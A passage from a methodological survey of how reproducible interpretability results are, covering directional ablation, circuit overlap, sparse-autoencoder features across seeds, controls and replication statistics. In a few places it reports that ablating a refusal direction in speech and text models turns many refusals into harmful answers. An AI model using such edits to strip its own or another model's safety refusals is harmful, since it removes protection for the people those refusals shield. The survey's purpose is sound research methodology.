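Later processing can also undo an ablation. When Foo and Lee removed a direction inside the audio encoder, the refusal margin did not change, but the encoder's final steps had undone all but 2–3% of the removal. The language model therefore received almost the same signal as before, and Foo and Lee rightly treat the result as uninformative. Removing a direction where the audio enters the language model changed G by only −0.013. Blanking out the encoder's entire output changed it by −4.7, so the model was using the audio, but not in a way that depended on that direction.

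### Marking layers only when separate tests agree

One remedy is to stop treating the highest point in a layer profile as the result. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters answer questions that name two countries and ask for the continent of one. Its charts mark a layer only when results from three separate sets of questions all show that the layer matters.

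Wei and colleagues divided 24 countries into four groups. They used examples from the first to estimate a two-dimensional space that distinguishes Africa, Asia and Europe, the second to choose layers, and the other two for validation. At each layer, they removed the activation's component in this space and measured how much this reduced the correct continent's advantage over the other country's continent. They then took the average reduction and subtracted the largest average reduction caused by any of eight random changes of the same size, which is a stronger control than removing a random direction.

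The charts mark a layer with a filled dot only if the result is positive in the selection group and both validation groups. They also show the unmarked layers, including those with negative values. For answers that name the continent, the marked layers were 27 to 36 of 36 in Qwen, 14 to 28 of 28 in Llama and 18 to 34 of 34 in Gemma. For a different direction, which represents the choice between two items, only four layers were marked, all in one model and one answer format. Isolated positive values elsewhere were not marked.

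If removing the estimated space were no more harmful than a random change, it would still do more damage than all eight controls about one time in nine by chance. It would do so in three independent groups one time in 729, which would falsely mark an average of about 0.05 layers across Qwen's 36. The real rate of false marks is probably higher, because a fitted direction can do more damage than a random one for reasons unrelated to the concept.

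The dots protect against a lucky choice of layer or test questions, but all three groups test the same estimate, which came from only six questions. Wei and colleagues separately checked whether the effect depends on the estimate, for a direction that represents whether the question asks about the first or the second country. They estimated it from all three pairs of countries in the first group, and again leaving out one pair at a time. Its effect at the earlier layers persisted in at least three of the four estimates in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama.

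How the direction was built mattered even more. In Qwen, removing a single direction shared by all country pairs at layers 32 to 36 did slightly less damage than the strongest random change, with a score of −0.20. Removing a direction built separately for each pair, at the same layers and on the same task, scored 3.09. This also removed about five times as much of the activation, so the larger effect may come from the amount removed as well as from the direction. Taken separately, the two results would lead to different conclusions about whether the late layers still depend on which country the question asks about.

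Researchers can also fix the layers before seeing the test data. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used 1,000 worked solutions to choose the layers and directions that they thought controlled plus and minus signs in five models' mathematics. They recorded their predictions, then tested them once on 2,253 new solutions, and 23 of 29 checks passed. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from choosing the peak layer after seeing the results, but it again tests only one estimate of each direction.

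Estimates should agree on the sign of an effect, and the effect should also meet a minimum size. Layer 8 of the speech model would pass a rule that required only more damage than random directions cause, because its effects of −0.10 and −0.12 are both larger in magnitude than the random limit of 0.02. Foo and Lee's threshold of 3.55 excludes layer 8, but it also excludes layer 16 once the harmless prompts change. A minimum chosen in advance, such as a fixed share of the original margin of 6.85, would at least not change with the estimate being tested.

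## Circuits and learned features: the same problem in other interpretability claims

Researchers also make claims about circuits, which are sets of components that perform a task, and about features that a second network extracts from the activations. Both are also estimates, and can change with the examples, the settings or the training seed.

### Circuits and the Jaccard index

Each transformer layer has attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add to it, so researchers can draw a model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of the components or edges that researchers credit with performing a task.

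To score an edge, they run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the information the task needs. They then repeat the normal run with that edge carrying its value from the corrupted run:

edge score = output with the edge's value replaced − normal output

They average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits A and B overlap:

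J(A, B) = number of edges in both / number of edges in either

Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 10 edges have a Jaccard index (J) of 10/30, or 0.33. If two circuits are the same size, the fraction of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other is 2J/(1 + J).

### How circuits change with the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks included Greater-Than, in which the model has to give a year later than one in the prompt, and indirect-object identification, in which it has to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

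They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. Each cell shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, followed by the mean circuit error:

| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
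|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42, error 0.21 | 0.74, error 0.24 | 0.64, error 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39, error 0.66 | 0.86, error 0.15 | 0.88, error 0.16 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67, error 0.11 | 0.88, error 0.03 | 0.89, error 0.01 |

For Greater-Than, the error had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the resamples, but two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.42 share only 59% of their edges. Someone who checked only the error would think the result was stable.

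The resampled indirect-object circuits in Llama, by contrast, give different answers from the model on two thirds of prompts, so their low overlap is evidence of poor circuits, not of several good ones. Resampling also changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because datasets of the same size should vary about as much either way. The two conditions may differ in something else, such as the number of prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, however, every resample gave the same circuit.

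Part of the instability comes from noise in the edge scores. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half its mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but small errors can still change which edges fall above the cutoff for selection. Suppose two edges near the cutoff have true scores 5% apart, and averaging over 100 prompts gives each score an independent standard error of 10%. The weaker edge will then rank higher about 36% of the time.

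The circuit also depended on the settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination gave a 28-edge circuit for Greater-Than with an error of 0.19, and another gave a 10-edge circuit with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The maximum possible for circuits of these sizes is 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. None of the resampled circuits in the table would qualify.

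### Seven analytic choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested whether different reasonable choices of method lead to the same conclusion about one model. It examined indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

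Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. The statement gave the circuit's size and the layers that dominated it.

Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the total. The next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Ignoring size, 47.9% of circuits pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late ones and 8.5% to the middle, so two statements about layers would disagree with probability

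1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.57

Much of this conflict comes from differences in circuit size. Mahale's counts imply that 2,692 of the 3,107 statements about distributed early-layer circuits came from circuits with at least 5,000 edges. A large circuit centred on early layers could contain a small one centred on late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs led to conflicting statements about the layers.

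No statement met Mahale's standard, which required at least 80% of combinations to agree. Even the simplest version, with two possible statements, reached only 72.9%. The results did support a weaker claim, that at a fixed size the circuits gave more consistent statements than random sets of edges did.

The evaluation metric had the largest influence, but fixing it lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the seed, which selected the prompts, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't rule out an effect from new prompts, because the other six choices varied and could produce most of the disagreement by themselves.

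### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Two circuits for the same behavior can differ completely because a model has redundant parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Components A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone reproduces the model perfectly, and so does B, but the two circuits share no components (a Jaccard index of 0). Testing more prompts would not settle which circuit is correct. Ablating one component at a time would help, because the output stays the same when either is removed, which a circuit containing only A cannot explain.

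Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that something similar happens in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, and the words came from groups that were rare or common in the training data. The extraction algorithm removes edges one at a time if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, so a small difference in the data can determine which of two redundant edges remains.

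The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found with one group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also supported a common mechanism. To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

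These results are good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words in this task. The tests could miss accuracy differences smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, and they did not cover individual token positions or features within a component.

Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable. Pairs of them agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement p_e expected by chance from how often each circuit is right:

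κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement. Kappa was 0.015, so chance alone would give about 59.7% agreement. However, the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, close to guessing between the two names, and we would not expect circuits that fail at the task to fail on the same examples. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

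The two studies are therefore compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and found circuits that worked, while Mahale combined many methods and included circuits that didn't work. Even if the circuits are equivalent, a claim that a particular edge is necessary may not replicate, much as quite different steering vectors can have similar effects.

Stable circuits can also be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks. With one discovery method, components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The recurring components were mostly general-purpose. Circuits made of individual neurons were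 more specific to their task, but only 3.9% of each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples.

### Features from different training seeds

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d_k is a unit vector, b is a constant vector, and z_k measures how active feature k is. Most of the z_k are zero for any one token. Ablating feature k subtracts z_k d_k, whereas directional ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. Because a learned rule sets z_k, two features with the same direction can have different ablation effects.

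In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half of the features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a tenth in almost none.

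Removing the unstable features did much less damage than removing the stable ones. The unstable features also occupied similar subspaces in different runs, which suggests that the autoencoders learned different axes for the same region.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a much worse result for other models, Gemma 3 and Llama, where only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a match in another seed at the same cosine threshold. That study required two features to be each other's closest match. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs, so differences in the models or in training may matter more than the matching rule.

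Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six easily computed statistics from a single run predict which features will recur. The best single predictor was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. Features with many similar neighbours were more likely to be stable.

### Carrying an ablation to another seed

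*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, November 2026) tested both the directions and the effects of matched features. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which encode images, so the percentages it reports may not apply to language models.

Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each and matched them with features in the other four. Li then ablated each feature and its match separately. If the ablations change the encoder's output by δ and δ′, the error is

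error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second ablation with exactly half the effect of the first, in the same direction, would just pass.

| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 | 70% |

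No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches between trained autoencoders. Chance matches therefore cannot explain why many ablations did carry over.

Pairs of features with similar directions could still fail. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 both for their directions and for the vectors that determine when they activate, but 208 of them failed. Differences in activation across tokens help explain this. If two features have the same direction and overall strength, but their activations across tokens have a cosine of 0.8, the error in what they remove at the edited layer is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

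Li computes intervals by resampling the features while keeping the trained autoencoders fixed. Like the intervals for ablated directions, they leave out variation between training runs.

### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

A result can also recur across seeds and still depend on how researchers remove a component. In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher trained three sparse autoencoders on layer 12, each from a different seed. All three had a prominent feature that responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Ablating the 50 features most associated with repetition lowered accuracy on a copying task by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points.

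The researcher then looked for the attention head that drove this feature in the main run. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, which looked like a simple circuit. But replacing the output with its average over the prompts (mean-ablation) raised the activity by 7%. For a different feature and head, both methods reduced the activity by about 30%, so mean-ablation does not always make an effect disappear.

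The two methods test different things. Suppose a head's contribution to a feature varies between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10. Zero-ablation removes all of it, including a constant part that later layers may rely on. Mean-ablation sets it to 10, which removes only the variation between prompts. The large effect of zero-ablation could therefore come from setting the contribution to a value the model never normally produces.

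Directional ablation has the same ambiguity, because it sets the component along r to zero. An alternative is to set it to its average, m:

x' = x − (x·r − m) r

If a component is about 11 with a property and 9 without it, setting it to zero and setting it to its mean both remove the difference between the groups. But setting it to zero, the usual method, also moves every activation about 10 units away from its normal range. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their circuit experiments with mean-ablation, so the choice matters less for those conclusions.

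### What random networks can explain

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper, which shares three authors with the circuit variance study, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its experiment on BERT, a Google language model, classifiers trained on each layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

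A random network can do this because it still gives each word a distinct vector, and a classifier can learn which words appear in negative reviews. In another experiment, a classifier that predicted the locations of places from Pythia-160M's word embeddings explained about 45% of the variance. It still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through randomised layers. The classifier did significantly better with the trained model's final layers than with the random ones, so training had added some information about location.

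Gerasimov and colleagues found a related problem with sparse autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred across seeds, but automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. High scores were therefore poor evidence that the features were reproducible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random weights as one explicit alternative. They work well for claims about what training adds to a representation but are less useful for ablation, because a random network does not already refuse requests or ask clarifying questions. Shuffled labels, which the paper also recommends, work better for testing a direction. Noël's random-sign directions are one version of shuffled labels.

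As with the random-direction control, a result that beats such an alternative still needs to be replicated. The comparison is also needed when a result does replicate, because even a direction in a random network could be very reproducible, since the same words would produce the same differences each time.

### How far the comparison with psychology and neuroscience goes

Psychology and neuroscience had trouble with small samples, many possible analyses and selective reporting. Mahale's results resemble a neuroscience case that the paper cites, in which research groups reached different conclusions from the same brain-imaging data. Preregistration became common in psychology in response to such problems, and it would also help in interpretability research.

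The comparison with psychology and neuroscience fits less well for the effort that checks require. Psychologists have to recruit new participants, and neuroscientists cannot restore a brain to an earlier state or change any part of it at will. Interpretability researchers can restore a model and change any part of it. Many checks need only one more run, and a bootstrap can reuse saved activations, so researchers have less excuse for leaving these checks out.

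Some checks still take a lot of compute. Computing exact scores for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes two runs per edge for each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore computed exact scores only for that model.

Exact reruns of an interpretability experiment can also give false confidence. Using the same model, prompts and code tests only whether the code gives the same answer, whereas repeating a psychology experiment with new participants automatically tests whether the result depends on the original sample. To test this in interpretability, researchers have to choose new examples deliberately and decide which prompts count as the same task, which in generalizability theory means defining the universe of prompts.

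Experiments that take little compute also make selective reporting easier. Someone with Mahale's 7,561 circuits could publish one that points to early layers or one that points to late layers, and anyone who reran the code would reproduce it.

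## What the cases share, and how to replicate an ablation claim

Studies of whether a direction or its effect is stable have changed different things. For example, Jalal-Kamali used new prompts of the same kind, while Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks and reworded their introductions.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | What the study compared | What survived |
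|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and colleagues | Topics | Model and writers | Cosines | The direction in English, but not in Yoruba |
| Noël | Framing | Task text | Cosines and classification scores | The direction within one framing, but not across framings |
| Braun | Type of prompt | Questions | Cosines and steering effects | The average steering effect |
| Jalal-Kamali | Half of the prompts | Model and layer | Cosine and ablation effects | A large drop in clarifying questions |
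| Foo and Lee | Harmless prompts | Model and layers | Ablation effects | The order of two layers, but not the size of the effect |
| Jiang | Training seed | Task | Ablation effects | A gap between the most readable and most fragile layers, clearly only in Mamba |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Model | Procedure | Ablation effects | No clear effect outside one model |

Of these seven studies, only Jalal-Kamali's and Foo and Lee's removed a second estimate of a direction from the same model. Neither reports enough separate estimates to measure how much the effect varies, which requires testing several directions on the same items.

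### Choosing the examples and the test

A replication needs a stated population, the range of examples and prompts the claim covers. For a claim about clarifying questions, this might be everyday requests in English from any writer. Noël points out that psychologists have discussed this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the words they had sampled as if they were the only ones of interest.

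If the claim is about a concept rather than one way of expressing it, each estimation sample should also use newly drawn wordings. In Noël's data, only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings. The choice of test framing accounted for 39.9% and the choice of deployment framing for 31.5%. Sampling more tasks under one pair of framings would not measure either source of variation.

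Researchers should also keep a complete record of who wrote each example, which Said and colleagues did not have.

The next step is to reserve some items only for testing, not for choosing the layer or anything else. Items that share a topic or writer should all go on the same side of the split.

Replicating an ablation claim requires a measure of behaviour that can change when the model is ablated. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task and on simple addition. The model got 99.5% of the copying items right and none of the additions. Accuracy on addition therefore could not fall further, and accuracy on copying could miss a loss of confidence that left the top answer unchanged. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks.

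A continuous measure can also change without much effect on the model's output. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal margin by broadly similar amounts in four speech models. This turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. It is best to report both a continuous score and the behaviour.

### Estimating and removing each direction

Researchers then draw K separate estimation samples of equal size, keeping related examples in the same sample. They estimate one direction from each sample, using a rule written in advance that specifies the layer, the token, the averaging formula, the numerical precision and the version of ablation.

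The version of ablation matters because researchers sometimes change it to get a usable effect. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. Removing the moral direction in the usual way did not give reliable results in their validation tests, so they subtracted the component twice:

x' = x − 2(x·r) r

This reverses the component instead of removing it and doubles the effect of estimation error. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the population direction, and the activation has no component along the sampling error, the sideways shift grows from 0.39a to 0.78a. Testing such a change in a pilot is reasonable, but every direction in the replication should then use the same version.

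A replication should also check that the software removes what it is meant to remove. Huang audited an existing program for switching off one attention head and found that it acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.06 with those from a corrected program, and the two programs' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. For directional ablation, a simple check is whether x·r equals zero immediately after the edit.

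### Matched controls

Each direction needs its own controls, removed from the same model on the same items. Random directions are a minimum. Jiang compared ablations with 500 of them and calculated

p = (number of controls with at least as large an effect + 1) / (500 + 1)

The smallest possible value is about 0.002, low enough to survive a correction for testing eight claims at once.

Removing a random direction usually has little effect, but there are exceptions. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examined whether models recognise responses whose opening someone else wrote, and compared the refusal direction with ten random ones. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the refusal direction left a recognition gap of 2.4%, while removing random directions left gaps of 14.7% to 19.9%. But in Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction closed the gap about as much as removing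 the refusal direction did. An ablation test with only one random control could easily miss such a case.

Directions estimated from shuffled labels are a harder test. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) added to multiple-choice questions a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Models then chose that option much more often. The paper estimated directions for the option named in the sentence and removed them, to test whether the models' later explanations depended on that information.

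In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the estimated direction had a larger effect than removing random directions drawn to match the variation in the activations. But directions estimated from shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on matching each question with the option its sentence named.

Ablating a control direction should also change the activations by about as much as ablating the real one. Using unit vectors does not ensure this, because removing a unit vector r from an activation x changes x by |x·r|, which differs between directions. In the Llama-3.2-3B comparison, the shuffled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the real one, so the size of the change does not explain why they did so well.

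The balance was much worse in the one experiment that met all of Eftekharizadeh's criteria. That experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and replaced the component along the direction with its value for a different option. The real direction changed the activations roughly three times as much as the shuffled controls and twelve times as much as the random ones, so its larger effect may simply reflect the larger change.

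Another useful control is a direction for something related to the task. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used 25 prompts that the model Minerva-7B had answered wrongly. Removing a direction for the false answer changed 22 responses and corrected 11 of them. Removing a direction for the true answer changed 12 responses, and removing a random direction changed 7, but neither corrected any. The true-answer control therefore disturbed the model more than the random one did, though still less than the target direction.

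With K directions, researchers can take each direction's effect and subtract the average effect of its controls. The K differences show how much of the effect is specific to the concept and how much that part varies across directions.

### How many directions and items

Suppose researchers test each of K directions on the same J items. The change in behaviour caused by removing direction k on item j is

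y_kj = μ + D_k + I_j + E_kj

Here μ is the average effect, D_k is how far direction k departs from it, and I_j is how far item j does. The remainder, E_kj, covers responses specific to one combination of direction and item, along with any randomness in the model's output. If the last three terms are independent and have standard deviations σ_D, σ_I and σ_E, the average of all the measured changes has variance

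Var(mean) = σ_D²/K + σ_I²/J + σ_E²/(KJ)

When outcomes are yes-or-no, each item changes by −100, 0 or +100 percentage points, so the last two standard deviations tend to be large. For example, the 50 changes in Jalal-Kamali's first ablation have a standard deviation of 51 points.

As an invented example, let σ_I and σ_E both be 40 points, which together give a standard deviation of 57. Let σ_D be 4 points and J be 400 items. The standard error with one direction is

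√(16/1 + 1,600/400 + 1,600/400) = √24 ≈ 4.9 points

With eight directions it is

√(16/8 + 1,600/400 + 1,600/3,200) = √6.5 ≈ 2.5 points

Researchers would have to estimate σ_D from their own results, which is difficult with few directions. The last column below gives the typical half-width of a 95% interval after allowing for that:

| Directions | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
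| 1 | 4.9 | No estimate of σ_D |
| 2 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Two directions are enough to reveal a large failure but too few to give a useful interval. Using more than eight helps little in this example, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the items.

An analysis that resamples only the items, with one direction, would report a standard error of

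√((1,600 + 1,600)/400) ≈ 2.8 points

The reported standard error is too small because it leaves out σ_D. The resulting 95% interval would contain the average effect only about 74% of the time. Adding items makes the problem worse. With unlimited items, the reported standard error would fall to zero, while the real one would still be 4 points.

To calculate the variance from actual results, researchers average over items to get K direction means, and over directions to get J item means. Then

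estimated Var(mean) = (variance of direction means)/K + (variance of item means)/J − (residual variance)/(KJ)

The subtraction is needed because the first two terms both include the residual variation. If the test items come in groups, such as several questions on one topic, each group should count as one item.

The average effect μ is the effect of removing a direction estimated from a sample of a given size, averaged over such directions. Using more directions makes the estimate of μ more precise, but each removal becomes more complete only if the samples are larger.

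Researchers should report all K effects as well as their average. Modgil (2026) did this in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, training a fluid-flow model from each of five new seeds and looking in each model for a direction that changed the flow's pattern but not its strength. Three of the five models had one, fewer than the preregistered minimum of four. With so few models, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

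### Fresh, disjoint and bootstrap samples

Researchers should ideally get separate samples by collecting new examples from the same population. If that is impractical, they can split their existing examples into disjoint groups or draw bootstrap samples from them.

Bootstrap directions look more alike than they should because they share the original sample's error. A bootstrap difference of means is

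d* = δ + e + e*

where e is the error in the original sample and e* comes from resampling it. Both have an expected squared length of about q‖δ‖². Two bootstrap directions share δ + e, whose squared length is about (1 + q)‖δ‖², and each has a squared length of about (1 + 2q)‖δ‖². Their expected cosine is therefore

(1 + q) / (1 + 2q)

As the true difference between the two groups shrinks towards zero, q grows without limit and the cosine between two bootstrap directions approaches 0.5. The cosine would therefore be about 0.5 even if the groups did not differ at all.

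The three methods compare as follows in the earlier model, where 64 pairs give a noise ratio of 0.25. To calculate the share removed, we again assume that the activation has no component along the sampling error.

| Method | Total pairs | Cosine between directions | Share of target removed | Cosine if there is no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fresh samples of 64 | 256 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
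| Four disjoint samples of 16 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four bootstrap samples of 64 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

For fresh and disjoint samples, the expected cosine between two estimates equals the share of the target component that each removes, because both are 1/(1 + q). If two independent estimates have a cosine of 0.9, each removes about 90% of the target component.

Disjoint samples are independent, but they are smaller, so the directions estimated from them are less accurate. Their effects will usually vary more than those of full-size estimates, and the average effect will be too small. Bootstrap samples keep the original size, and the spread of their effects can approximate σ_D if the effect changes smoothly with the direction. But each bootstrap direction adds resampling error to the error in the original estimate, so ablating it also removes less of the target than ablating the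 original estimate does. If the original estimate happened to tilt towards an important feature, most of the bootstrap directions would tilt the same way.

The jackknife is another option when examples are scarce. Said and colleagues used it to calculate intervals for their cosines. Applied to ablation, it would mean leaving out one topic at a time, estimating the direction again and repeating the ablation. With m topics, the standard error is

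SE = √( ((m − 1)/m) × Σ(T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)² )

where T₍₋ⱼ₎ is the effect without topic j and T̄ is the average of these effects. Suppose that 15 such effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error would be 1.8 points, because estimates that share almost all their topics vary much less than independent ones. The jackknife can fail if the behaviour has a sharp threshold.

Fresh samples are harder to get for some behaviours than for others. Scherbakov and colleagues could generate hundreds of stories for each concept, but Aamir and Bin Adil got only 17 usable questions from one of their models. When a behaviour is this rare, a jackknife or bootstrap may be the only practical choice. If the examples are generated, even fresh samples share the tendencies of the model that wrote them.

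### Seeds that replicate nothing

Eftekharizadeh used three random seeds, which changed the controls but not the direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction had a larger effect than the matched random directions with all three seeds. This rules out a lucky draw of controls as the explanation, but it is not evidence that other questions would give the same result. Eftekharizadeh says so and treats the three seeds as a single analysis.

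New questions did change another result in that study. On the questions used to settle the design, removing the direction in Llama-3.2-1B moved the explanation by 0.18% of the shift that came from naming a different option (95% interval 0.03% to 0.35%). On the test questions, the effect was −0.06% (interval −0.13% to 0.01%). Running more control seeds on the original questions would not have revealed the problem.

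Huang's exact reruns had the same limit, since they produced identical files apart from the time stamp. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 500 was more informative. The selected heads still mattered much more than the controls, but the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for addition weakened (the p-value rose from 0.078 to 0.274).

Reruns are still worth doing, because many projects fail even this test. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to check interpretability research and applied it to 30 projects, ten by people and twenty by AI agents. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, mostly because of errors in running the code. In one project, the rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, and the system found that the original had used only some of the examples.

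### Replicating a layer profile

To test a claim about layers, researchers should use each estimation sample to estimate the directions at every layer and measure all the effects. They can then compare layers within each sample, which is more precise than comparing them across samples because sampling errors at different layers are often similar.

Suppose four samples give reductions of 6, 14, 9 and 11 points at layer 10, and 9, 16, 13 and 14 points at layer 16. The averages are 10 and 13, and separate 95% intervals for the two layers would overlap widely. But layer 16 has the larger effect in every sample, by 3, 2, 4 and 3 points. The average difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 for new estimation samples. To cover new test items as well, researchers can apply the crossed model to the difference between the layers on each item.

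Cho and colleagues' study is a good candidate for this kind of replication. They estimated the moral direction at each layer from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. Reversing the direction in Qwen2.5-7B raised the correlation between the model's ratings of objects' worth and their real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. They found a similar pattern in two other models, which supports the general result. But they used the same 96 sentences for all three models, so a quirk of those sentences could have affected all three sets of results.

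If the claim is about the best layer, researchers should report which layer ranked first in each sample. Noël similarly recommends reporting the full spread of best layers instead of the most common one. If the best layers in six samples are 14, 15, 15, 16, 16 and 17, the results support a claim about a band of layers, but not about layer 15. Choosing two layers to compare in advance avoids the selection problem.

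### Reading the results

Two directions with the same true effect can have different measured effects by chance. In the invented example, they would differ by about 2.8 points when tested on the same 400 items, and by about 4 points on different items. Researchers can decide beforehand how large a difference would change their conclusion, then compare that size with the estimate of σ_D.

If both the directions and their effects agree, the result has replicated for that population of examples. The direction could still track a property other than the one claimed. A direction for message length or for the ambiguity of a request can be as reproducible as one for sentiment or for the intention to ask a question. At this point, controls for length and ambiguity are more useful than more samples of the same kind.

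Similar directions can have different effects because the behaviour has a threshold or because the model is especially sensitive to the small difference between them. A continuous measure can help to identify a threshold. If the directions have similar effects on that measure and only the yes-or-no outcomes differ, they probably do much the same thing, with results that fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Comparing the sizes of the edits may also explain the difference.

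When different directions have similar average effects, as Braun and colleagues' steering vectors did, researchers should compare the effects item by item. If the same items change, the directions may act on the same later computation; otherwise, the similar averages may be a coincidence. The effects may also be similar only because none of the directions does anything, or because removing almost any direction of that size would do similar damage. Controls with shuffled labels can help detect general damage. Even results that pass these checks support a claim about the effect, not about one particular direction.

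When neither the directions nor the effects agree across samples, a result from one sample is not a reliable finding about the concept. Larger samples can help to find the cause. If the cosine rises roughly as 1/(1 + q) predicts, sampling error explains the disagreement, and a large enough sample may remove it. If the cosine levels off well below 1, the samples probably come from populations with different directions, as with Noël's framings. Researchers then have to state which framing the claim applies to, or look for something the directions have in common.

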